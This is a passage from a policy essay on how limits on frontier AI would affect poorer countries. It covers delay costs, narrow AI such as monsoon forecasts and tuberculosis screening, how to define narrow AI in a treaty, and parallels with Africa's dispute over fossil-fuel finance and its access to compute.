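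Some benefits of AI would reach poor people even if they never used it. If a future model in California found a better malaria vaccine, children in Chad could get it through clinics that already vaccinate them. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) estimates that neglected tropical diseases make up about 12 per cent of the world's disease burden yet attract less than 1 per cent of research spending. But AI alone probably wouldn't change companies' priorities, according to the report, because the patients would still have little money. New drugs also need trials in people, which a more capable model can't do much to speed up.

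This is a serious argument, and the part about low literacy is the most convincing. But it depends on a forecast about systems nobody has tested, and some obstacles would remain however good the software became. A farmer with perfect advice still needs credit to buy fertiliser and somebody to buy his maize, and a school without electricity can't charge a tablet.

### Counting the cost of a delay

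How much harm a delay does depends on why adoption is slow. Suppose a better diagnostic model would save 10,000 lives a year in some country once all its clinics used it, and limits delay the model's release by *d* years.

Clinics might start preparing for the model only when it comes out, and then take up its use at a steady rate until all of them have it. A delay moves the whole process back by *d* years, so the number of extra deaths is eventually:

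10,000 × *d*

A two-year delay leads to 20,000 more deaths whether adoption takes 4 years or 20, but slower adoption spreads them over a longer period. If adoption takes 4 years, all of these deaths occur in the first ten years. If it takes 20, 9,000 occur in the first ten years and the other 11,000 come later.

Alternatively, clinics might prepare anyway, by getting electricity, phones and training, so that any clinic that was ready could use the new model on the day it appeared. If none is ready at the start and all are ready after *T* years, the average share of clinics that are ready during the delay is *d*/2*T*. Those are the only clinics that lose anything, so for delays no longer than *T* the number of extra deaths is:

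10,000 × *d*² ÷ 2*T*

| | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics prepare only after release | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Clinics prepare anyway, over 20 years | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Clinics prepare anyway, over 4 years | 5,000 | 80,000 |

If a country prepares for AI slowly and keeps preparing during a delay, a short delay does little harm, but one five times as long causes 25 times as many deaths. A country that expects to be ready for AI in the 2040s could accept a two-year pause with little harm and would still have good reason to refuse a permanent one.

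The assumption that clinics prepare anyway seems closer to the truth for ordinary improvements. The Kenyan mentor reached its users through WhatsApp, and its developers could replace GPT-4 with a newer model without the users having to learn anything. New uses, such as robots that help in surgery, would need their own preparation after release. The argument about the poorest amounts to the case in which a better model needs no preparation at all. Every clinic could then use it at once, and a two-year delay would again result in 20,000 lost lives.

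These deaths have to be weighed against the danger the delay is meant to reduce. If the country has 50 million people, 20,000 deaths are 0.04 per cent of its population. A two-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.04 percentage points. But diagnosis is only one use of AI. If all the delayed uses together would do a hundred times as much good, the delay would have to lower that chance by 4 percentage points, and many people who worry about AI would doubt that it could.

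### Jobs that a delay might protect

The calculation leaves out the harm that new AI could do to poorer countries. Most countries that escaped poverty in the past sixty years did so by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and automation in rich countries threatens that route. The Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could eliminate as many as 60 per cent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. India and the Philippines have relied more on call centres and other office services, which AI may be able to take over. If it does, poorer countries could lose more from AI used abroad than they gain from using it themselves, and slower AI development would give them time to find other work.

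The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank reports that on one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. But some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no effect. Only about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries could be automated by generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries.

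A cap on future models would protect only the jobs that current models can't do. It might help a seamstress in Dhaka, because replacing her would take far better robots than factories have now. It would do much less for a call-centre worker in Manila, because companies have hardly begun to use the capabilities of existing chatbots, which can replace workers as well as help them.

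## Can narrow AI replace general AI as clean energy replaces fossil fuels?

Poorer countries would lose less from a cap on frontier AI if they could get most of the technology's benefits another way. Rich countries have long suggested that poorer ones skip coal and go straight to solar and wind. Skipping an older technology and adopting its successor directly is called leapfrogging. The equivalent for AI would be to rely on narrow systems, such as those that forecast rain or read X-rays, instead of increasingly capable general ones.

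### Phones without landlines

Kenya had about 300,000 landlines in 2000, roughly one for every hundred people. A landline needs a wire to each building, which made villages expensive to connect. A single mobile mast could serve everyone within several kilometres. Customers bought their own handsets, often second-hand, and prepaid for calls in small amounts. Kenya now has more mobile subscriptions than people, and most of its households never had a landline. In 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which let people send money by text message, so many Kenyans began making electronic payments before they had a bank account. Developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages in the same way, according to The Irish Times.

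Customers in Europe, Japan and the United States bought the expensive early mobile phones. Their purchases paid for the research and factories that made later phones cheap, so Kenyans did not have to pay for inventing the technology.

### Solar power in Pakistan and Africa

Pakistan imported 2.5 gigawatts of Chinese solar panels in 2021 and 16.6 gigawatts in 2024, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025). Most went onto roofs and farms, where official statistics missed them. In *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy*, Jones, Imran and colleagues (2026) estimate that such systems produced 10 per cent of the country's electricity in the year to June 2023 and 28 per cent two years later. The 28 per cent figure assumes 38 gigawatts of installed panels. The lowest estimate they drew on, 27.5 gigawatts, would put the share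 at about 22 per cent.

Few buyers needed a climate policy to persuade them to buy solar panels. Electricity bills had risen by 155 per cent since 2021, and the grid kept failing. Meanwhile, world panel prices fell by nearly half, and Pakistan exempted panels from import duties and sales taxes until mid-2025, according to WRI, an environmental research institute. Electricity from a home system with a medium-sized battery now costs about 20 rupees per kilowatt-hour, compared with 40 from the grid and 120 from a diesel generator. As farmers switched, the share of Pakistan's tubewells driven by diesel pumps fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025.

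Africa started later, and solar still generates less than 5 per cent of its electricity, but China exported 18.8 gigawatts of panels there in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2024 (Semafor's *China’s solar panel exports to Africa surged in 2025* (2026)). The energy think tank Ember expects Africans to install 17 gigawatts of solar in 2026, up from 12 in 2025 (Down To Earth's *Africa’s solar boom is bigger than official statistics reveal* (2026)).

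These installation figures are uncertain. PV Tech's *Africa’s hidden solar boom revealed* (2026) explains that Ember combines Chinese export data with a typical installation rate from the EU and five other markets, where about 73 per cent of panels are installed within six months. African buyers may install them more slowly. *Africa’s Solar Inflection Point* (Amoah and Bazilian, 2026) compares 58.1 gigawatts of panels shipped since 2017 with the 23.4 gigawatts that an industry association has recorded in operation. Some of the difference is unrecorded rooftop panels, and some may be panels in warehouses.

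### What solar panels cannot yet do

Solar panels produce nothing at night, and Pakistan's power cuts have moved to the evening. The country's battery imports rose from 1.4 gigawatt-hours in 2024 to 4.6 in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Pakistan imports 4.6 GWh of BESS in 2025* (2026). Yet all the lithium-ion batteries it imported from 2018 to 2025 could store only about 5 per cent of one average day's solar output. African countries spent $2.6 billion on Chinese batteries and $2 billion on Chinese panels in 2025, according to Zawya's *Africa primed for solar breakthrough after record capacity growth*.

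When richer households buy less power from the grid, other customers have to cover more of its fixed costs. The Pakistani government estimated that households selling solar power to the grid had shifted $563 million in costs onto others by December 2024, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge*. In heavy industry, solar can run a cement plant's motors, but the kilns still burn conventional fuels to reach the temperatures they need.

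Nearly all the cost of solar comes at the start, so the total cost depends heavily on interest rates. A $1,000 system paid off over 20 years costs about $80 a year at 5 per cent interest and $160 at 15 per cent. Diesel costs more in the end, but a poor family can buy it a litre at a time. High interest rates are also part of the dispute between African countries and lenders over gas.

Even in Pakistan, solar has added more electricity than it has replaced. Grid generation fell by only 3 per cent in the two years of the boom, because people used most of the new electricity for things they could not afford to run before, such as fans and air conditioners.

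Leapfrogging therefore seems to work when three conditions hold:

- The substitute does the job the buyer wants done.
- It costs less than the older technology, so choosing it is no sacrifice.
- People can buy it in small units, such as one handset or a few panels, without waiting for a government to build a network.

Daytime electricity in Pakistan meets all of these conditions. A cement kiln fails the first, and many families still can't afford the upfront cost of round-the-clock power.

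### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Narrow AI met these conditions in India in 2025. A farmer who sows at the first shower may lose the seed if a dry spell follows. The national weather service forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, weeks ahead, but that date is a poor guide to when steady rain will start elsewhere. In May and June, the agriculture ministry texted AI-based local forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead of the rain.

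Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they made the forecasts. They began with the dates on which steady rain had started in past years. As each week passed without it, they ruled out the earlier dates and rescaled the rest:

chance it starts next week, given that it hasn't started = chance it starts next week ÷ chance it hasn't started yet

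In one region, steady rain starts in the week after 26 June in about 9 per cent of years. If it has not started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42 per cent, because in roughly four years out of five the rain has already come by then. An experienced farmer knows something like this without AI, so the researchers decided that a forecast was worth sending only if it beat this calculation. At longer ranges, the AI models alone did not.

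So they combined the calculation with two AI weather models. Google's NeuralGCM adds neural networks to the equations of physics, while AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learned entirely from data. The combined method relies more on the AI for the coming week and less for a month ahead. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, its error a week ahead was about 15 per cent smaller than that of the calculation alone, and it kept a smaller advantage at four weeks.

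In 2025, the monsoon reached Kerala by 24 May, well ahead of schedule, and the press reported an early monsoon. It then stalled for weeks, as the forecasts had predicted. Predicting this correctly in an unusual year is impressive, but the tests on earlier years are better evidence, and they show a modest gain.

The whole programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). That covers making the forecasts, testing the messages and sending them, but apparently not developing the models, which Google and the European Centre had already paid for, just as others had paid for the invention of mobile phones.

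Conventional weather forecasting needs supercomputers, which is one reason tomorrow's forecast in a low-income country is sometimes worse than next week's forecast in a high-income one (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*). A trained AI model can run on a laptop, according to a project scientist quoted by the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025).

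What farmers did with the forecasts is less clear. In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 per cent said they had changed their planting decisions, such as when to sow, according to AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. These surveys had no comparison group, and some farmers may have given the answers they thought the government callers wanted. The non-profit PxD ran a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha, described in its *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. But both groups received text messages and only one also got recorded calls, so the comparison can show only what the calls added.

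A trial in Telangana in 2022 provides stronger evidence, though with a different institute's forecast. Researchers gave the forecast to farmers in 100 villages and withheld it in another 100, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Farmers planted 22 per cent less land if they learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected, and 21 per cent more if they learned it would come earlier. Food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent, though floods made the effect on profits hard to measure.

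The organisers planned to extend the Indian programme to 11 countries in 2026, according to *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026).

### Tuberculosis and proteins

Medicine has a similar case. Many poorer countries have X-ray machines but too few radiologists to check the images for tuberculosis. Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, tested five AI products on nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka and checked the results against a laboratory test. All five did better than the Bangladeshi radiologists. Using any of them to decide who needed the laboratory test would have halved the number of tests and still caught over 90 per cent of cases. The World Health Organization has recommended such software for people aged 15 and over since 2021.

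The best-known narrow AI system in science is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 competition to predict protein shapes the entrants had not seen, AlphaFold's typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 (Jumper and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). DeepMind and its partners have since published over 200 million predicted structures, which a student in Nairobi can look up for free. Researchers use the predictions as a starting point for work on new drugs.

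### Narrow tools that depend on general models

None of these systems replaced general AI. The monsoon models replaced supercomputer forecasts or provided forecasts where there had been none. The X-ray software does work that radiologists did, and AlphaFold saves time in laboratories. A solar panel competes directly with a diesel generator, but no narrow system does the job of a chatbot that can both explain fractions and help with a loan application.

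A ministry that tried to assemble many narrow tools, one for each job, would lack the data to train some of them. Weather models were trained on decades of measurements, and AlphaFold on well over 100,000 known protein structures. Nobody has a comparable record of correct answers to the questions a Luo-speaking farmer might ask. People also often don't know which tool they need until they have talked the problem through with someone.

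Developers increasingly get round this by giving a general model a narrow job. The tutor in Edo State and the business mentor in Kenya both ran on GPT-4. Google made MedGemma, a medical model, by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical data. Other developers use general models to write the code for narrow tools. The Innovation Commission suggests that language models could also turn forecasts into advice for individual farmers. If governments stopped developers from advancing general AI, many of these tools would improve more slowly.

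A cap on new training of general AI models would leave the current ones in use. Weather models, which are narrow AI, could keep improving without better chatbots because they learn from weather data. A chip embargo would hurt narrow AI more than a cap would, because developers train narrow and general systems on the same chips.

### Can a rule tell them apart?

A treaty that exempted narrow AI would need a test that inspectors could apply. The task a developer built the system for would not be a reliable test, because training on one task can produce broad abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, and in learning to do it well the model picked up grammar, facts and some programming. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. A system that only found and exploited software flaws could still have attacked Hugging Face.

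Inspectors could look at the training data instead. This test works well for weather models, because a model trained only on temperatures, winds and rainfall cannot write a convincing fraudulent email. It works badly for models that have to converse, because learning a language takes a great deal of general text. Some narrow data is also dangerous, since a model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a virus. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

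Training compute is easier to count, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the breadth of the model's abilities. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models, a general chatbot, took about 7 × 10^23. Miotti's cap of 10^24 would have banned the protein model but allowed the chatbot.

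The European Commission combined several of these tests in guidelines it published in 2025. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, so hard cases depend on a judgement about how narrow the model's tasks are.

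The most direct test would be to examine what a finished model can do across many subjects, but by then the developer has already built it. Examiners can also miss abilities that appear only with better instructions or a little further training. Several narrow systems linked together may also do things that none of them can do alone.

These failures matter less if the cap is high. GraphCast, another Google weather model, was trained for about four weeks on 32 chips. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that would be only a fiftieth of Miotti's cap. Governments could ignore everything that small and examine only the few larger systems whose developers claimed they were narrow. This approach would stop working if governments kept lowering the cap as training got cheaper. Training AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, so it would exceed a cap of 10^21, and inspectors would then have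 to decide which of thousands of modest scientific models were narrow.

### Advice from countries that did not follow it

Poorer countries were right to resent being told to choose solar by countries that had grown rich on coal. But a Pakistani farmer choosing a pump has no reason to care who recommended solar. It saves him the price of diesel, so he would buy it even if nobody had heard of climate change. The charge of hypocrisy hardly matters once the clean substitute is cheaper, but it still matters for cement kilns and for power after dark, where somebody has to pay the extra cost of being clean.

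A Kenyan minister could make much the same objection about AI. American companies that write most of their code with general models have little credibility in telling her that narrow tools such as rain forecasts and X-ray software are enough. A common cap, which would also bind those companies, would partly answer her objection, but export controls would not.

Narrow AI is probably already good enough at forecasting rain, screening X-rays for tuberculosis and predicting protein shapes that people would choose it with or without a cap on advanced AI. A health ministry, for example, would want the X-ray software either way. Narrow AI is nowhere near that point for teaching, general advice and programming, where the closest substitute for a future frontier model is an existing general model.

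## What does Africa's dispute over fossil-fuel finance show about access to compute?

Running an existing general AI model takes chips and electricity, and many African countries depend on foreign lenders and companies for both. Since 2017, some of those lenders have stopped paying for oil and gas projects to limit climate change, and several African leaders have called them hypocrites. Governments that limit AI could face the same accusation if they withhold loans, chips or cloud services (computing power rented over the internet) from Africa while they keep building data centres at home.

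### From the World Bank's decision to the Glasgow pledge

In December 2017 the World Bank announced that it would stop financing "upstream" oil and gas, meaning exploration and extraction, after 2019. It could still finance an upstream gas project in one of the poorest countries if the project clearly helped poor people get energy and fitted the country's commitments under the Paris Agreement. The decision did not cover gas-fired power stations.

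Other lenders went further. Britain moved to end its fossil-fuel finance abroad in December 2020, and the United States announced a similar policy in August 2021, according to E3G's *Coal @ COP26*. At the Glasgow climate summit that November, about 25 countries and several public banks promised to end new public support by the end of 2022 for "unabated" fossil-fuel projects abroad, meaning those without equipment to capture the carbon. They allowed exceptions only in "limited and clearly defined circumstances" consistent with 1.5°C of warming. UNFCCC's *End of Coal in Sight at COP26* estimates that the pledge could move $17.8 billion a year into clean energy.

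The pledge applied to projects abroad, so each signatory could keep subsidising gas at home. Human Rights Watch's *CSOs Welcome Political Commitment to End International Oil, Gas and Coal Finance* (2021) describes it as a political commitment, which means no court could enforce it. Some African signatories joined the rich countries. Mali was among the first, and Global Trade Review's *Public finance institutions pledge to end fossil fuel support* (2021) also lists the East African Development Bank.

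### Osinbajo, Museveni and Ramachandran

Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice-president, had already attacked such policies in August 2021 in "The Divestment Delusion", an essay for *Foreign Affairs* that BusinessDay reprinted. He wrote that sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, with a billion people, had caused under 1 per cent of all carbon emissions to date. The region had 81 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with 108 gigawatts in Britain by his figures. In a speech a year later he put Britain's capacity at 76 gigawatts, but even on that lower figure Britain had about 14 times as much capacity per person as the region. He added that if these countries tripled their electricity use and generated all the extra power from gas, world emissions would rise by only 0.6 per cent.

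Yoweri Museveni, Uganda's president, used the same 0.6 per cent in October 2021. Museveni (2021), in *Letting us use reliable energy doesn’t mean a climate disaster*, complained that Western aid money went into wind and solar projects that left Africans with unreliable power. The figure comes from Energy for Growth Hub's *What happens to global emissions if Africa triples down on natural gas* (2020), which sets out the sum:

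1.02 billion people × 528 extra kilowatt-hours each × 0.417 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour ≈ 0.22 billion tonnes a year

World emissions were then 37.1 billion tonnes. The sum counts only carbon dioxide from burning the gas. If 3 per cent of the gas leaked as methane before burning, the warming effect over a century would be about a third larger. Adding South Africa doubles the figure to 1.2 per cent.

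A bigger weakness is that the people in this calculation stay poor. Even after tripling their electricity use, they would each have about 800 kilowatt-hours a year, a fifth of what people in Britain use. If they used as much as the British and all the extra power came from gas, they would add about 4 per cent to world emissions. The calculation is good evidence that a few more gas plants would do little harm, but it does not show that Africa could industrialise on gas without harming the climate.

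The economist Vijaya Ramachandran did take growth into account. In *Let Them Eat Carbon*, she and Baker (2022) projected emissions for the 29 poorest countries, which have 8 per cent of the world's people and produced under 0.5 per cent of its carbon dioxide in 2018. If their emissions grew by 8 per cent a year until 2035, four times the recent rate, these countries would still produce less than 2 per cent of the world's total. The two also pointed out that Germany's coal plants emit four times as much as those of Pakistan, Uzbekistan, Laos and Bangladesh combined.

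Governments in rich countries could reply that they had not banned gas and that private lenders were free to pay for it. Ramachandran and Baker answered that no electricity company in these countries is creditworthy, so nobody signs a long-term deal for a power station there without a public loan or guarantee. A German company can build a gas plant without a development bank, but losing public finance may well end a Malawian company's project.

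### African campaigners against new gas

Many African campaigners supported the limits. Two of them responded when the International Energy Agency (IEA) suggested that Africa could produce more gas until 2030. Thuli Makama, who runs the Africa programme at the campaign group Oil Change International, said northern countries were turning the continent into a "fossil fuel shopping mall". Anabela Lemos of the Mozambican group Justiça Ambiental blamed the country's gas rush for land grabs, lost livelihoods and conflict.

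Their statements appear in Oil Change International's *International Energy Agency understates gas expansion risks for African communities* (2022). It estimates that 71 per cent of projected new African oil and gas output runs an added risk of becoming stranded (losing its value before it has paid for itself) because it is costly to extract or in a region new to the industry. It also reports that foreign multinationals own 66 per cent of all the projected output, and that 83 per cent of the capacity of Africa's existing and planned liquefied gas terminals is for export.

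The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because companies build most such terminals to export gas by ship. Gas reaches Nigerian power stations by pipeline, and the figure excludes pipelines. Osinbajo had a domestic example in the Azura-Edo plant, which international lenders helped to build and which raised Nigeria's generating capacity by a tenth. But power stations can be stranded too. Osinbajo expects a gas plant to run for 25 to 30 years, so one that opened in 2027 would have to compete with the solar panels and batteries of the 2050s.

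The IEA's *Global energy crisis shows urgency of accelerating investment* (2022) takes a position between the two sides. The agency expects renewables to provide over 80 per cent of Africa's new generating capacity by 2030, since solar is already the cheapest source in many places, but thinks fertiliser, steel and cement makers may need more gas. Burning all the gas that companies had found in Africa but not yet developed would emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 30 years. That amount can look trivial or significant depending on the comparison. It would raise Africa's share of all emissions to date from under 3 per cent to 3.5 per cent, but it is also about a fifteenth of the 150 billion tonnes that can still be emitted if warming is to be limited to 1.5°C.

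### The search for gas in 2022 and the reversals of 2025

Russia invaded Ukraine less than four months after the Glasgow pledge, and European governments looked for gas elsewhere. Italy agreed to buy more from Algeria, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, travelled to Senegal and offered to help develop its gas field. The World Economic Forum's *Africa must act quickly on its gas reserves, IEA report* (2022) reported that Africa could send Europe an extra 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year by the end of the decade. European countries also brought coal plants back into service.

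Osinbajo (2022) noted in *Just and Equitable Energy Transition for Africa* that many of these countries had been urging limits on fossil-fuel finance barely a year earlier. Europe's buying also raised gas prices for poorer importers. Museveni, in *Europe’s Failure To Meet Its Climate Goals Should Not Be Africa’s Problem*, was angriest that Western money was now available for African gas as long as the gas went to Europe. "We will not accept one rule for them and another rule for us," he wrote. He had a stake in the dispute, because his government was backing a pipeline to export Uganda's oil.

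The lenders changed course again in 2025. After President Trump returned to office, the United States left the group of Glasgow signatories, and in March its Export-Import Bank approved a $4.7 billion loan for a plant to liquefy Mozambican gas, mostly for export. In June the World Bank's board lifted its ban on nuclear power, but the bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff that the board had not yet agreed whether to finance gas extraction. But in December Britain withdrew $1.15 billion of support from the Mozambican project.

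These reversals damaged trust in two ways. First, European governments had presented the limit as something the climate required, but made exceptions for themselves when it became expensive. A finance minister in Lusaka or Maputo could reasonably conclude that they would also abandon the next such limit if it became expensive for them. Second, a power station takes years to plan and decades to pay off, so a borrower needs to know that the lender's rules will outlast an election in Washington or a cold winter in Berlin. African oil producers have responded by setting up their own lender, the Africa Energy Bank, to replace the Western money, according to allAfrica's *The Real 'Gift From God'*. Museveni wrote that Africans were turning to Chinese, Turkish and Indian investors because they did not lecture them.

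### A limit on loans rather than on use

The objectors' complaint does not depend on a right to burn gas. Rich countries kept using gas at home and restricted only public finance for projects abroad, which they hardly needed themselves. The rule applied to a fuel and listed no countries, but in practice it selectively restricted those that could not borrow elsewhere.

Governments can fairly answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that they may decide how to spend their own taxpayers' money, and that declining to pay for a neighbour's gas plant is not the same as forbidding it. But governments founded development banks to lend where private banks won't. If they withdraw that lending from the poorest borrowers to protect the climate while keeping their own gas plants, the borrowers bear much of the burden of a policy that restricts the lenders less.

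### How little computing power Africa has

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), written for the Chinese-backed World Internet Conference, puts Africa's share of the world's most powerful supercomputers at under 1 per cent. It also states that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as they cost developed countries. The passage's only footnote cites the Green Compute Coalition of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development. The Hub, led by Italy and the UN Development Programme, works to expand African computing, so it has a stake in the figures.

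A GPU costs a larger share of income in Africa mostly because incomes there are lower. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* explains that computing costs about the same everywhere in dollars, but that a GPU costs 75 per cent of annual GDP per head in Kenya and 69 per cent in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per head is about $2,000, so that GPU costs roughly $1,500, the price of a good gaming card. A data-centre chip such as the H100 costs around $30,000, or 15 years of Kenyan GDP per head. The price relative to local income matters much more to a clinic that charges Kenyan fees than to a Nairobi company that sells software to Europeans.

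The supercomputer figure probably comes from the TOP500, a ranking of the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit test results. Many AI companies don't submit theirs, so the ranking is a poor measure of who can run AI. Zeng and colleagues also put American private investment in AI at $10.91 billion in 2024, a tenth of the figure in the Stanford index they cite, which is a reason to check their other numbers.

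Data-centre capacity is a better measure, and it points to the same conclusion. Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 0.6 per cent. The continent has 19 per cent of the world's people and 3.1 per cent of its electricity demand, according to the Atlantic Council's *The role of natural gas in Africa’s energy transition* (2025). Africa's share of data-centre capacity is therefore about a fifth of its share of electricity demand. Baker McKenzie expects African capacity to triple to about 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, which would only keep pace with the rest of the world.

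The shortage affects African developers directly. In *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, Tsado and Lee (2024) analysed 11,000 members of Zindi, an African network for data scientists that Lee co-founded. One per cent had GPUs in their offices and 4 per cent paid for them in the cloud. The other 95 per cent worked on ordinary laptops or on a free Google service with usage limits.

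### Data-centre loans, cloud accounts and chip licences

No group of lenders seems to have pledged to limit funding for data centres, as the Glasgow pledge did for fossil fuels. Public lenders have been helping to build data centres. In 2025 the World Bank's private-sector arm lent $100 million to Raxio, which runs them in several African countries.

The older limit on gas finance could still hold back computing. Baker McKenzie finds that power now delays data centres more than money or chips do. If a Nigerian data centre needed its own gas plant, the Glasgow signatories could refuse to fund the plant even if they didn't object to the chips. Developers are partly getting round this by building solar farms and batteries with their data centres.

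The US Commerce Department's removal of foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 resembled the gas case more closely, although Americans lost access to the model too. Chip licences resemble the gas case most, because the US government can require them for foreign buyers but not for American companies at home. A January 2025 US rule would have capped chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. Poorer countries could make nearly the same complaint about such a rule as Museveni did.

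The African objection to limits on fossil-fuel finance would not apply to a worldwide cap on training, because the cap would restrict American developers first. It would apply if governments enforced the cap by refusing loans for every large data centre in Africa, while American companies kept similar buildings and only promised not to misuse them. Inspecting all large data centres by the same rules would avoid this unequal treatment.

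Osinbajo's argument from small numbers also works less well for AI. A 10-megawatt data centre, about a fortieth of Africa's present capacity, could hold some 7,000 H100s, enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 in about three months. GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model, but this shows that a tiny share of the world's computing can support a large training run. A lender worried about dangerous training would have to assess what each data centre could do. It could freely fund small ones and chips suited to running models rather than training them.

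### Who uses a power station and who uses a data centre

A clinic in Kisumu can't run a refrigerator on electricity from Frankfurt, but it can use an AI model running there with a delay of perhaps a fifth of a second. Losing a loan for a data centre therefore does much less harm than losing one for a power station, provided that the clinic has electricity, an internet connection and a way to pay.

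A data centre in Kenya may also do little for Kenyans. Its owner can sell the computing time to companies in London, just as Mozambique's gas goes to foreign buyers. Kenya's environment minister, Deborah Barasa, raised the same concern about emissions and water. Nation's *AI and the environment* quotes her as saying that if AI serves global markets and leaves its footprint in the Global South, "that is an environmental justice issue". She added that Kenya still wanted the investment. Before lending, a development bank could ask how much of the computing local users would get.

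Another difference is that demand for compute is less certain than demand for electricity. So many Africans lack electricity at home that the need for more power stations is clear. But World Economic Forum (2025) reports that many African data-centre operators have partly empty racks because GPUs are expensive and demand is uncertain. More data centres would not fix that, but donors can give developers time on machines elsewhere. AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced that, together with Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, it would provide 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 African innovators. On average, that is enough for each of them to run a little over one GPU nonstop for a year.

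### Sovereignty, price and the risk of losing access

Supporters of local hardware object that remote access leaves Africans permanently dependent. Citizen Digital's *Kenya unveils region’s first GPU-Powered AI infrastructure*, a report on a launch in Nairobi, quotes a speaker as saying, "No country and no continent should outsource its intelligence." The argument is partly legal, since a health ministry may not want patients' records on a server where a foreign court can demand them. It is also about skill, because people who only rent chips don't learn to install and run them.

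Tsado and Lee argue that local hardware is also cheaper. They estimate that $1 million would rent cloud GPUs for ten start-ups for five hours a day over two years. If donors instead bought chips and installed them in Africa, they estimate, the same money would serve 15 start-ups for ten hours a day over five years, or seven and a half times as much use. But their figures imply a cloud price of about $33 an hour for what they describe as one A100, an older Nvidia chip, which is roughly what Amazon then charged for a server with eight A100s. At $4 an hour for a single chip, the two options would cost about the same per hour of use. Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, promotes local hardware.

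Price is a reason to rent chips outside Africa. In May 2026 an H100 chip rented for about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to a price tracker. Its chief executive, quoted by allAfrica, blames scarce supply and expensive energy. A ministry running eight H100s all year would pay about $440,000 more at the African price. That may be worth paying for hospital records or tax systems, but probably not for a start-up's experiments.

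The extra money buys the ministry some protection against losing access. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. Accidents can also cut off access. In March 2024, damage to undersea cables disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries. Ghanaians whose local networks still worked could have kept using a model running in Accra.

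A government that owns its data centre would still depend on foreign suppliers, because the chips would almost certainly come from Nvidia and most would need replacing after about five years. But it would have more time to react if those suppliers cut it off than if a cloud provider cancelled its account. For most African governments, it probably makes sense to buy a small number of chips to keep in the country, use them to run downloaded models for services that cannot stop, and rent cheaper computing for the rest.

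## Are carbon border charges and chip export controls protectionist?

Rich countries can restrict trade as well as loans. Since January 2026 the European Union has made importers liable for a charge on the carbon dioxide emitted in producing steel, cement and a few other goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. European officials defend the carbon charge as climate policy, and American officials defend the chip controls as a national security measure. Critics call both protectionist, meaning that their main purpose is to favour domestic companies over foreign ones.

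### How the EU charge works

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) extends the EU's carbon market to imports. European steelmakers must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which makes their steel more expensive than steel from a country without a carbon price. For years the EU gave them most of these allowances free, to keep customers from switching to foreign steel made with just as much carbon. It is now withdrawing the free allowances and charging importers instead.

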